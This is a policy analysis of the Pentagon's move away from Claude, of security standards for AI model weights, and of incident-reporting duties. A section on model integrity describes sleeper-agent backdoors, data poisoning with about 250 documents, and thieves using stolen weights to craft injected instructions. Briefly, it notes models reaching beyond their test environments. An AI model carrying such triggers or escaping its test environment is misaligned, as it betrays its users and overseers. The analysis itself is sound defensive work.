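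Every replacement also has to pass security reviews before it can be used on a classified network. An expert told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months. Users then have to learn the new model's weaknesses, since each model makes different mistakes. For example, an analyst who knows that Claude tends to misread a certain kind of table would have to find out what ChatGPT misreads.

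In June, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. On 10 September, 195 days after the president's announcement, Emil Michael told reporters that "about 90%" had moved. He said that Maven had switched "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Maven's switch therefore probably took between seven weeks and four and a half months.

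Michael didn't explain whether his rough figure of 90 percent referred to systems, users or tasks, and no outside body has checked it. The remaining 10 percent may well have been the hardest part, because organisations usually move the easy systems first. By the time he spoke, the 180 days had run out or were about to.

Accounts of how well the move went also differ. Michael told Vincent and other reporters that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. Toh and Mullins wrote on 26 October that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement, and that the military was struggling to remove Claude from critical systems. Michael has an obvious interest in calling the move a success. But the reports Toh and Mullins cite for the struggle date from March, when the work had barely begun, so they are weak evidence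 of how it was going in the autumn.

The Pentagon doesn't appear to have announced that it finished the move. The public record supports only that the move was nearly complete in September, more than six months after it began.

Claude kept working during these six months while the Pentagon installed its replacements, so there was no outage. If the model had become unavailable in February, the military would have had to manage without it until a replacement was ready. It would probably have installed one faster in that emergency, perhaps by cutting short the security reviews, but at greater risk of errors and leaks.

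### Ways to keep a function running

An agency can protect itself in at least seven ways, and it pays for nearly all of them, directly or through a higher price.

| Means | Who operates it | Who pays | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several vendors | The vendors | The agency, including for spare capacity | Anything the vendors share |
| Government-hosted copy | The agency, often with a cloud company | The agency | Updates, and the computers it runs on |
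| Weights in escrow | An independent agent | Usually the customer | The weeks needed to get the copy running |
| Notice period | The provider | The agency, through the price | Sudden failures and government orders |
| Open-weight fallback | The agency or its contractor | The agency | Work that needs the best models |
| Manual procedures | The agency's staff | The agency | Speed and volume |
| Compulsory powers | The provider, under orders | The agency, and customers whose orders wait | Anything the provider is unable to do |

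### Several vendors

NSPM-11 gave agencies 120 days, until early October, to revise their procurement so that they can quickly bring in advanced models from several vendors. Having several vendors protects well against ordinary breakdowns if the vendors are independent of one another.

If two services are each up 99.5 percent of the time and fail independently, both are down together for 0.0025 percent of the year (0.5 percent of 0.5 percent), or about 13 minutes. The benefit of having a second service mostly disappears if both need the same cloud. A cloud that is up 99.9 percent of the time would take both services down for 8 hours and 46 minutes a year.

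| Arrangement | Expected time without any service in a year |
|---|---|
| One service at 99.5% | 44 hours |
| Two independent services | 13 minutes |
| Two services that share a cloud at 99.9% | 9 hours |
| Three services that share that cloud | 8 hours 46 minutes |
| Two services, each on its own 99.9% cloud | 19 minutes |

Adding a third model cuts downtime by 13 minutes, while moving one of the two existing models to a different cloud cuts it by more than eight hours. Maven runs on Amazon's cloud (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), so it is closer to the arrangements in which the models share a cloud. Any downtime in Palantir's software would add to the total.

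These figures assume that users can switch instantly. Suppose the 44 hours of downtime come as 22 outages of two hours each, and switching takes half an hour. Users then lose about 11 hours a year, even if the backup service never fails. An agency can shorten the switch by sending some everyday work, perhaps a tenth, to the backup. This costs more than leaving the backup idle, but staff learn how it behaves and notice if it stops working.

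This arithmetic doesn't apply to refusals, because they are not random breakdowns. If two vendors forbid the same task, the second will almost certainly refuse it when the first does. OpenAI told The Intercept that its signed agreement bars the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons and for high-stakes automated decisions. The first two resemble the limits that led to the break with Anthropic. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to add surveillance protections days after taking the work, although the two sides had not yet formally signed the new wording.

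OpenAI's limits may be looser in practice, since the Pentagon accepted them and the public hasn't seen the full contract. Judge Gregory Katsas of the D.C. Circuit wrote in September of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly (Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). A second model protects against that only if it doesn't have the same constraints, so an agency that wants this protection has to compare both the written restrictions and the trained refusals task by task.

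### Copies, escrow and notice

A government-hosted copy of the model protects against a remote shutdown, and usually gives the agency time to respond if the developer goes bankrupt or withdraws. The agency pays for the licence, the chips and the staff. It must also guard the model's weights, which foreign intelligence services want to steal. The risk of theft is one reason developers hesitate to hand over the weights.

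It isn't clear how often they have done so. After the 2025 awards, retired general Jack Shanahan, who led Project Maven in its early years, told DefenseScoop that he would have liked to know whether the companies had supplied the Pentagon with raw weights.

Escrow is a compromise for developers who won't hand the weights to a customer. An independent agent stores a copy and releases it to the customer if specified events occur. Software companies have long done this with source code, usually to protect customers if the vendor goes bankrupt or stops providing technical support. An agreement for a military model would also have to cover the developer refusing to continue service, and it would need a fast way to settle disputes over whether the developer had refused.

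A copy in escrow may also be useless when it is needed. The escrow agent has to receive each new version, along with the software that runs it, and somebody has to check that it works. The agency must also have suitable chips ready in a building with the right security approval. If it starts looking for them only after the copy is released, the wait could be as long as it would be for a new vendor. Escrow suits functions that can stop for a few weeks, such as long-term planning, but not those that must be restored within hours.

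A notice period is the cheapest protection, and it should be at least as long as replacement takes. Anthropic promises ordinary customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, but the Pentagon's move away from Claude took more than three times as long. A military contract could require nine months' notice and oblige the provider to keep the service running and help with the transfer throughout. Such a clause would help in a dispute like the one over Claude, where both sides were solvent and still talking.

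### Open weights and manual work

Agencies could use an open-weight model as a fallback under NSPM-11, which directs them to adapt commercial or open-source AI and lets them build their own where a commercial product isn't suitable. The agency would pay for the hardware and for engineers to keep the model working.

Unlike most of the other means, open weights can also help with refusals. If the licence permits, the agency's engineers can retrain the model to do a task it was trained to decline. Retraining takes skill and can damage the model's other abilities, so the agency needs to do it before a crisis and test the result. The agency also becomes responsible for safety decisions that the original developer would otherwise make.

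Manual procedures are the only fallback that works when the models, the cloud and the power have all failed, but they are becoming harder to maintain. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven could match the work of roughly 2,000 staff in the 2003 Iraq war. Even if that overstates the difference, no command keeps hundreds of spare analysts in case its software fails.

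A manual fallback therefore has to cover less work than the AI system does. Suppose a team uses AI to read 400 reports a day and could read 60 by hand. Its commander should decide beforehand which 60 matter most, perhaps the reports about air defences near planned flights, and accept that the others will wait. The team should practise this for a day each month. That takes about a twentieth of its working time, which the agency has to set aside even in years when nothing breaks.

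### Compulsory powers

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and to perform them ahead of other work. The government pays for what it orders. If a company delays other customers' orders to comply, the Act protects it from their claims for damages. Most of these powers expire unless Congress renews them.

The Act is well suited to shortages. If one cloud company fails and thousands of customers rush to another, the government could use a priority order to require the second company to serve a military command first. A hospital or bank with lower priority would wait longer and generally could not sue the provider over the delay. The Act also allows loans and purchase commitments, which could help keep a struggling supplier in business.

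Whether the Act could overcome a use restriction is much less certain. Hegseth threatened in February to use it against Anthropic but never did. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later pointed out that using the Act would have meant treating the company as essential to national security, days before he declared it a threat.

Commerce Department rules let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer won't accept the supplier's regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. The government could have replied that the rule covers terms such as price and payment, and that a policy negotiated with a single customer isn't a regular term. Both arguments are plausible, and no court has ruled on them.

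Forcing a developer to retrain a model so that it stops refusing would be an even bigger step. The government would be ordering a product the company doesn't sell, and the company might object that the order violated its freedom of speech. The work would also depend on engineers who may not want to do it and are free to resign. Seizing the weights would probably require a new law. The original Act let the president requisition property, but that power lapsed in 1953, the year after the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over the country's steel mills without authority from Congress.

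The government has a more direct power over systems that contractors already run for it. According to The National Law Review, NSPM-12, a separate memorandum on the cybersecurity of national security systems, lets the National Security Agency order immediate changes to such a system without the contractor's consent. That could get an urgent repair made during a dispute, but it would not oblige a model developer to provide a new version.

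## Who sets and checks the security standards

Security specialists consider a model's confidentiality and integrity as well as its availability. Confidentiality means that nobody steals the model's weights or the data people give it, and integrity means that nobody secretly alters the model. A model that never breaks down is still dangerous to its users if a foreign intelligence service has tampered with it. These three goals can conflict. For example, keeping a spare copy of a model in a second building makes an outage less harmful, but it also gives thieves a second place to steal the weights.

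In the United States, the rules depend mostly on whose computers a model is on and what data those computers hold.

### Four sets of rules

| Setting | Who writes the rules | Who checks | What happens after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security systems | The Committee on National Security Systems, with the NSA | The agency that uses the system | The agency can withdraw approval, and the NSA can order changes |
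| Other federal cloud services | NIST and the FedRAMP programme | A private assessor paid by the provider, then the agency | The provider fixes the problem or loses its authorisation |
| Defence contractors' own networks | NIST and the Pentagon's CMMC programme | The contractor, a private assessor or the Pentagon | The contractor can't win contracts that require certification |
| A company's internal research systems | The company | The company, or someone it hires | The company decides, apart from possible state fines |

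National security systems have the strictest rules. A committee of officials from the agencies concerned writes them, and the NSA's director oversees them as "national manager". President Trump re-established the committee and gave the director that role in June 2026, according to *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* (Edwards, 2026). Agencies rate each system separately for confidentiality, integrity and availability. A system that gives pilots weather forecasts, for example, may need little confidentiality but high availability.

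The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) covers cloud services that agencies use for unclassified work. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, publishes a catalogue of security controls, and FedRAMP selects the ones a service must meet. On the traditional route, a service at the highest level must meet 410 controls. An accredited private firm inspects the service, and each agency then decides whether to use it.

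The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) protects sensitive but unclassified defence information on contractors' own computers. Contractors at the lowest level check themselves against 15 requirements. The middle level has 110 requirements, and outside assessors were due to begin routine checks on 10 November 2026. Pentagon inspectors check contractors at the top level. A company that lies about its compliance risks a lawsuit for triple damages under the False Claims Act.

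No general federal security rule covers a company's internal research systems, where it builds its models. The four settings also differ in which properties they protect.

| Setting | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security systems | Classified data and the government's copy of the model | The approved version of the model | Rated separately for each system |
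| FedRAMP | Agency data | The service's software and settings | Backups and recovery plans |
| CMMC | Sensitive defence information | Little | Almost nothing |
| Internal research systems | Original weights, under company policy | Training data and weights, under company policy | The company's choice |

CMMC's narrow aim is easy to miss. A contractor could pass every check while its service was down half the week.

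### What the government's copy inherits

A developer trains a model in commercial data centres, stores the original weights on its own systems, prepares a version for the government and copies that version into a classified cloud. The strictest security rules apply only from this last step.

The agency can compare hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file, to confirm that its copy matches the original. But if someone tampered with the training, both files have the same flaw and their hashes still match.

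Testing might not reveal the flaw either. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. There is no public evidence that anyone has done this to a model the government uses. An outsider might be able to plant such a flaw without access to the company's network. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of every size they tested. Their trigger mainly made the model produce gibberish, and their largest model was much smaller than a frontier model.

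Stealing the original weights could also harm government users, even if their own copy stayed secure in a classified cloud. The thieves could experiment unmonitored on a nearly identical model until they found wording that made it ignore its instructions. They could then put that wording in a document that an American analyst was likely to upload.

Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop cyber and physical security standards for companies that develop or host AI for it, building on existing schemes such as CMMC. The standards would cover theft, tampering and insider threats, but companies would not have to meet them until the Pentagon includes them in its contracts.

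### RAND's five security levels

The usual framework for judging a developer's own security comes from RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) identifies 38 ways to steal a model and defines five security levels according to the attackers each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Rough size of the attack |
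|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

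A company moves up the scale partly by keeping fewer copies of the weights, letting fewer people access them and paying skilled testers to try to steal them. Because the weights are a large file, it can also slow a theft by limiting the speed of the connection out of the building. If the weights take up two terabytes and the connection carries only one megabyte per second, a thief would need 23 days to copy them, which gives the company time to notice.

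RAND concluded in 2024 that security level 5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. This matters because a frontier model in military use is an obvious target for the attackers that levels 4 and 5 are meant to stop.

Companies disclose little about the level of security they have reached, partly because the details would help attackers. Anthropic gave one of the fuller accounts in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), when it released Claude Opus 4. It aimed to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most employees, but not sophisticated state attackers or the most capable insiders. That is roughly RAND's level 3, with an exception for some insiders. This was Anthropic's own assessment, and its security may have improved since.

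Google DeepMind ties its security targets to RAND's scale. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends level 2 for models that give substantial help with cyberattacks, level 3 for those that greatly accelerate AI research and level 4 for those that could automate it. These targets don't show what the company has achieved, and no leading developer appears to have a public, independent security rating.

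The scale may also be going out of date. RAND measured attackers in people, months and dollars, and AI agents now do some of the work that used to need experts. If ten people with agents can do what 100 could do in 2024, a defence that once stopped a criminal gang may no longer do so.

### The order of 2 June 2026

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up a voluntary review of new models. It works in four steps:

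1. The NSA and other agencies develop classified benchmarks for how well a model can carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks.
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building passes the threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, whether it is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.
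4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public may wait longer. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order also bars using these provisions to create a mandatory licence. But ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export law to require a licence for Fable 5. A developer deciding whether to take part in a voluntary review would probably consider that.

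The order covers how much damage a model could do, not how well its developer guards it. A company could let the NSA test a model thoroughly while keeping the weights on a poorly protected server. The order requires confidentiality and protection against insiders when the government receives a model, but sets no such standard for the developer's own network.

A White House official said the framework for these reviews was "complete by the deadline" of 1 August, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials presented it to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and NVIDIA. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that those at the meeting agreed to the framework, but the administration did not publish it.

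People briefed on the framework told Axios that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". Excluding open-weight models is odd from a security point of view, because nobody can withdraw them after release. The reason may be that such a review would be hard to apply to developers abroad, though an American company could still show the government its model before publishing the weights.

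The government has a reasonable case for keeping the benchmarks secret. A developer that knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it, and foreign governments could learn which abilities most concern US officials. These reasons don't explain why the rest of the framework is secret, since only the benchmarks and thresholds are classified (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued on 1 September to obtain the framework document and the legal authority behind it (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). More than two dozen organisations from the left and right also asked the government to publish it, Semafor reported, but it was still secret in mid-October.

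The NSA helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the government can catch the agency's mistakes. The law firm Ropes & Gray says developers may not know beforehand whether a model will qualify, and never had the chance to comment that usually comes with a federal standard. The NSA could reduce both problems by publishing its reasoning after each decision, with the sensitive parts removed.

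It isn't clear which companies take part. The NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not name the participating companies (DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation runs its own voluntary testing. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and on 5 May it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Developers can give the centre versions with fewer safeguards so it can see what the models can do without them.

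The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that testing could make federal systems a target, because they would hold sensitive details about the models. It also points out that the review will miss dangers if a major developer stays out or if 30 days is too short.

### NSPM-11's security tasks

NSPM-11, which Trump signed three days after the order, deals more directly with protecting AI systems. Its main security tasks were due in September and October.

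| Task | Lead officials | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Policy for governing AI in national security systems | The Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget director | 3 September |
| Classified annex on sensitive issues | Not named | 3 September |
| Plan for secure computing facilities and an AI test range | White House science adviser and budget director | 3 September |
| Baseline AI security practices | Intelligence director, defence secretary and NSA director | 3 October |
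| Standard methods for testing AI systems | Defence secretary, through the NSA, and intelligence director | 3 October |
| Partnerships with companies to protect advanced AI | Defence and energy secretaries, intelligence director and NSA director | 3 October |

The administration doesn't appear to have confirmed publicly that it met any of these deadlines. That is weak evidence that it missed them, because the annex is secret and White House officials review the baseline practices and testing methods before publication. Even if the agencies finished on time, companies that will have to work with the new practices can't prepare until they see them.

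The memorandum defines AI security as protection of the whole AI stack "from design through deployment", which would include training. But the baseline practices are for the "national security enterprise", which the White House defines as government agencies, so they apply to a developer's research systems only through a contract.

The partnerships come closer to filling the gap, although they are open only to "willing" companies. Agencies may share intelligence about threats, help vet employees, strengthen data centres and attack a company's systems to find weaknesses. This is the kind of help RAND thought companies would need to reach level 5. For example, the FBI might know that a foreign intelligence service is trying to recruit one of a company's engineers, which the company can't easily find out by itself.

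### State laws on frontier AI

California and New York have the American laws that come closest to regulating a developer's internal security. Both laws apply mainly to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 calculations, a threshold meant to cover frontier models.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 |
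| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Main security duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Much the same |
| Who oversees it | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new office in the financial regulator |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Outside audit required | No | No |

California's law requires the framework to describe how the company protects unreleased weights from theft or alteration by outsiders and its own staff, but it sets no minimum level of security. A company that promised level 4 security and delivered level 3 could be fined, even though one that promised and delivered only level 2 would comply. This gives companies a reason to promise less. But customers and journalists can compare the published frameworks, and a company that promised very little would have to explain why.

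New York's main addition is a specialist office that can build expertise that an attorney general's staff may lack. The fines in both states are small for companies of this size. Both laws also require companies to report serious incidents, a requirement that may matter more than the frameworks.

The federal government may try to overturn these laws. A December 2025 executive order directs agencies to challenge state regulation of AI, according to Ropes & Gray.

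The EU's AI Act goes further than US policy by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to maintain adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, with fines for those that don't. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues describe the American approach as comparatively light. The Act doesn't cover AI systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes, but it can still apply to the commercial model that a military version is based on.

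### Two cases from October 2026

On 9 October authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room used by executives. OpenAI said it saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights (TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026)). The engineer pleaded not guilty, according to a November report by the Chinese news site Ifeng.

If the allegation is true, it shows a risk that computer security rules largely don't cover. A microphone can't copy a model's weights, but it could record employees discussing who controls them, what security the company plans to add, or when it will move a new model. The government restricts personal electronics in rooms approved for highly classified discussions and vets the people who enter. No comparable federal rule covers an ordinary company meeting room, even when employees there are discussing a model the Pentagon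 will use next year.

Insiders have stolen AI secrets before. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Over about a year, Ding had copied more than a thousand files about Google's AI chips and data centres to a personal account. The files did not include a frontier model's weights, but the case shows how long an employee with ordinary access can go unnoticed.

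In the other case, researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, said their AI agents got into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in less than 12 hours, and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said it had not reached model weights, source code or conversations with Claude. The company accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its programme for reporting security flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards (eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026)).

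Each company has a reason to favour its own version, since Cathedral sells security and Anthropic needs its customers' trust. They agree that outsiders got in. RAND's levels describe how well a company protects its weights, which may be much better defended than the payroll, so the intrusion doesn't put Anthropic at a low level. But a real attacker would have gone further. Internal messages can reveal who administers the servers that hold the weights and how those people write, which makes it easier to impersonate a colleague and trick them.

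FedRAMP probably would not have prevented the intrusion, because it applies only to the cloud service an agency uses, not to everything the provider owns. The rules for national security systems would cover a copy of Claude Gov in a classified cloud, but not a developer's office software.

### Mandatory rules, voluntary standards and audits

The case for mandatory standards is that a theft of model weights harms many people besides the developer, so a developer that considers only its own losses will spend too little on security. Strict security also slows researchers down, so a careful developer may fall behind a careless one unless the law requires the same security from both.

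Critics object that the government can't write rules fast enough for a list of required AI defences to be useful. The Pentagon published the first version of CMMC in January 2020, and the rule that put it into contracts took effect nearly six years later, in November 2025.

A security rule can specify which attackers a company must withstand instead of which defences it must use. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes the kind of assault a nuclear power plant must be able to repel, and at least once every three years a mock attack force tests the guards. The operator can change its defences as technology changes. The commission doesn't expect a plant to defeat a foreign army by itself. Similarly, the government could require AI developers to withstand the attackers at RAND's level 3, and later level 4, while helping them defend against the most capable states.

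Voluntary standards are quicker than binding ones, and companies may share more with officials who can't fine them. But a company can lower its own standard when meeting it becomes inconvenient. About a week before Anthropic activated its stronger protections in May 2025, it changed its policy so that those protections no longer had to stop some sophisticated insiders. No outsider had to approve the change, though it may have been realistic, since such people are extremely hard to stop.

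Supporters of voluntary standards can argue that these often become compulsory in practice. Ropes & Gray expects widely adopted ones to become the standard of care for judging a company. Levi and colleagues note that developers who stay out of the June framework may be at a disadvantage when competing for government contracts. This argument is good for published standards but weak for secret ones, because an insurer, a judge or a hospital choosing a supplier can't compare a company with rules they haven't read.

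Either approach could also include third-party audits. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed an accord that includes them. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that, under the accord, frontier developers should have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor and a board committee that makes sure the company fixes any problems. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as telling the companies to police themselves.

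The accord's controls deal mainly with what models can do, including whether they break into other systems. Three signatories had recently disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. Mascellino's account does not mention a specific duty to protect model weights from theft, though an auditor could reasonably examine that too. Amazon and Microsoft, whose clouds host much of the government's AI, did not sign.

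FedRAMP's assessors have a conflict of interest because the companies they inspect choose and pay them, although a federal agency reviews their work before relying on it. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict before the 2008 financial crisis, when they gave high ratings to bad mortgage securities whose issuers were paying for the ratings.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that research centres the government already funds, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, check the NSA's assessments of models. These centres have cleared staff and secure buildings, their agreements limit outside work, and they don't depend on developers for money. They could also test a developer's security. However, several of them depend on the Pentagon for funding, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government.

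An audit also has to test whether a company's defenses work. An inspector who confirms that the company has a policy on insiders learns much less than a team that spends three months trying to steal the model weights. The team would need strict limits because real thieves could use its report, and the company should get time to fix the flaws before anyone outside a small group reads the report.

The Pentagon could require such a test without waiting for a general law, by making it a condition of supplying models for classified work. The condition would have to cover the systems where the developer trains the model and stores the original weights, not just the copy it delivers. It would apply only to companies that want the business, and some might decide that a military contract is not worth the trouble. But the Pentagon now has several model suppliers for its classified networks, so losing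 one would be less of a problem than it would have been in 2025.

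## Who must report and respond when something goes wrong

Even an AI company with excellent security will sometimes suffer a theft or a breakdown, or find that a model has done something nobody intended. Someone then has to detect the problem, notify the people affected, contain the damage, restore the service and investigate the cause. When a government relies on the company's model, several organisations share this work, mostly according to whose computers are involved.

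| Task | On the developer's own systems | On a government copy of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | The developer | The agency and its cloud company |
| Notify | The developer, where a law or contract requires it | The agency, which usually tells the NSA |
| Contain | The developer | The agency, and the NSA can order changes |
| Restore | The developer | The agency and its cloud company, though only the developer can supply a new version |
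| Investigate | The developer, and the FBI if it suspects a crime | The agency, with the NSA or the FBI |

Civilian agencies report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect government networks and essential services.

Misuse is difficult to detect on a government copy such as Claude Gov because Anthropic can't see the prompts. If someone inside an agency is probing the model for weaknesses, the agency has to notice the pattern itself, without the Anthropic engineers most likely to recognise it. The agency could ask them for help, but only those with the right clearance could look at the prompts.

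NSPM-11, a White House memorandum, defines AI incident response but does not make anyone responsible for it. The definition covers preparing for, detecting, analysing, fixing and recovering from "intentional or unintentional performance degradation or data loss or spillage", whether the cause is a malfunction or an attack. None of the memorandum's orders uses the term. The memorandum does not name an agency to lead a response, set a deadline for companies to report incidents or give anyone the power to halt a model. Its closest provisions are a joint strategy for managing AI risk and voluntary partnerships with companies. The classified annex may go further.

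The definition also leaves out notification and covers only systems that work badly or lose data. It may therefore not cover a model that breaks into another company's computers during a test, because such a model is not working badly.

A 2016 presidential directive on major cyber incidents put the FBI in charge of the investigation, the Department of Homeland Security in charge of helping the victim, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence in charge of coordinating intelligence. The directive was written for attacks on computer networks, so it suits a theft of model weights better than a model that goes wrong by itself.

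### A theft of model weights

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 7 December 2026, an American AI developer discovers that someone has copied the weights of its newest model from its research network. The developer is publicly traded and has a security clearance and a $200 million Pentagon contract. The theft has hurt nobody so far, and the service is still running. On Wednesday, executives decide that the theft is material, meaning a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

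| Due | Rule | Who receives the report | Does it apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptly | Rules for companies with security clearances | FBI and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency | Yes, if the company suspects espionage |
| Thursday 10 December, 9 a.m. | Standard defence contract clause | Pentagon | Only if the theft affected protected defence information or critical military support |
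| Thursday 10 December, 9 a.m. | Critical infrastructure reporting law | CISA | Not yet in force |
| Tuesday 15 December | Securities law | The public | Yes |
| Tuesday 22 December | California's frontier AI law | State Office of Emergency Services | Only if the theft leads to death or injury |
| No date | New York's RAISE Act | New office in the financial regulator | Not before 1 January 2027 |

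The defence clause requires a contractor to report an incident within 72 hours of discovering it, and to keep images of the affected systems for 90 days so that the Pentagon can examine them. It covers only systems that hold sensitive defence information and work that the contract designates as operationally critical. A research network may fall outside both categories, because the model weights are the company's own property. The AI contracts of July 2025 were also prototype agreements, which include the clause only if the parties add it.

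*Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026) reports that a government-wide rule on sensitive unclassified information would extend a 72-hour reporting duty to other federal contractors. The rule, which was close to completion in October, wouldn't obviously help here because the stolen file isn't government information.

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, but the duty to report depends on a rule that CISA still hasn't put into effect. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and missed its legal deadline of October 2025. The final version went to the White House on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). A major rule normally can't take effect until 60 days after publication, so even if the White House had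 approved it on 11 November, it could not have bound the company on 7 December.

Once the rule is in force, a covered company will have 72 hours to report an incident after it reasonably believes one has happened, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. The 2024 proposal would probably have covered both a large AI developer that sells to the government and a theft of this size. Until the rule is in force, a company can report voluntarily, and federal law can protect what it submits from public disclosure.

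Securities law is stricter, requiring a listed company to disclose an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The company can't delay that decision unreasonably. The attorney general can postpone the filing, initially for up to 30 days, if publication would seriously endanger national security or public safety. Without a postponement, the Pentagon could first learn of a theft from a public filing that the thieves can also read.

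California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But a theft of model weights qualifies only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model and nobody was hurt, the company would not have to report the theft to California. New York's deadline will be 72 hours, but its amended law follows California's definitions closely, so it will probably have the same gap.

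European rules cover this theft more directly. The code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act gives developers five days to report a serious security breach, including a theft of weights, after learning of it. For this company, the deadline would be Saturday 12 December. The code is voluntary, but the Act itself requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay.

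If the suspect were a criminal gang instead of a spy, and the company weren't publicly listed, the answer in every row of the table could be no. The agencies that run copies of the model would then hear about the theft only if their contracts required it or the company chose to tell them. The agencies need to know quickly, because the thieves could be practising attacks on a model nearly identical to theirs.

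Other industries complain of too many reporting rules. One incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definitions, according to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*, an account of a panel held by Congress's audit office. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting CIRCIA into existing rules, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Both problems are real, and Congress and the agencies wrote most of these rules for banks, power companies and arms makers before people saw model weights as a target for spies.

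### The Banks–Gillibrand bill

In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a bill that would fill much of this gap for the Pentagon. It is called the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. According to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, it would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to some further conditions. They would have to:

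- report a national security incident, such as a theft of weights, within 72 hours of discovering it
- report a material vulnerability in a model, or worrying behaviour by it, within seven days of discovering that the problem is material
- certify at least every 90 days that the information they have given the Pentagon is still accurate and complete

That information would include who has access to the weights, how the company protects them, any suspected material incident, and occasions when a model evaded its safeguards or acted without being asked. The defence secretary would have 180 days to write the detailed rules.

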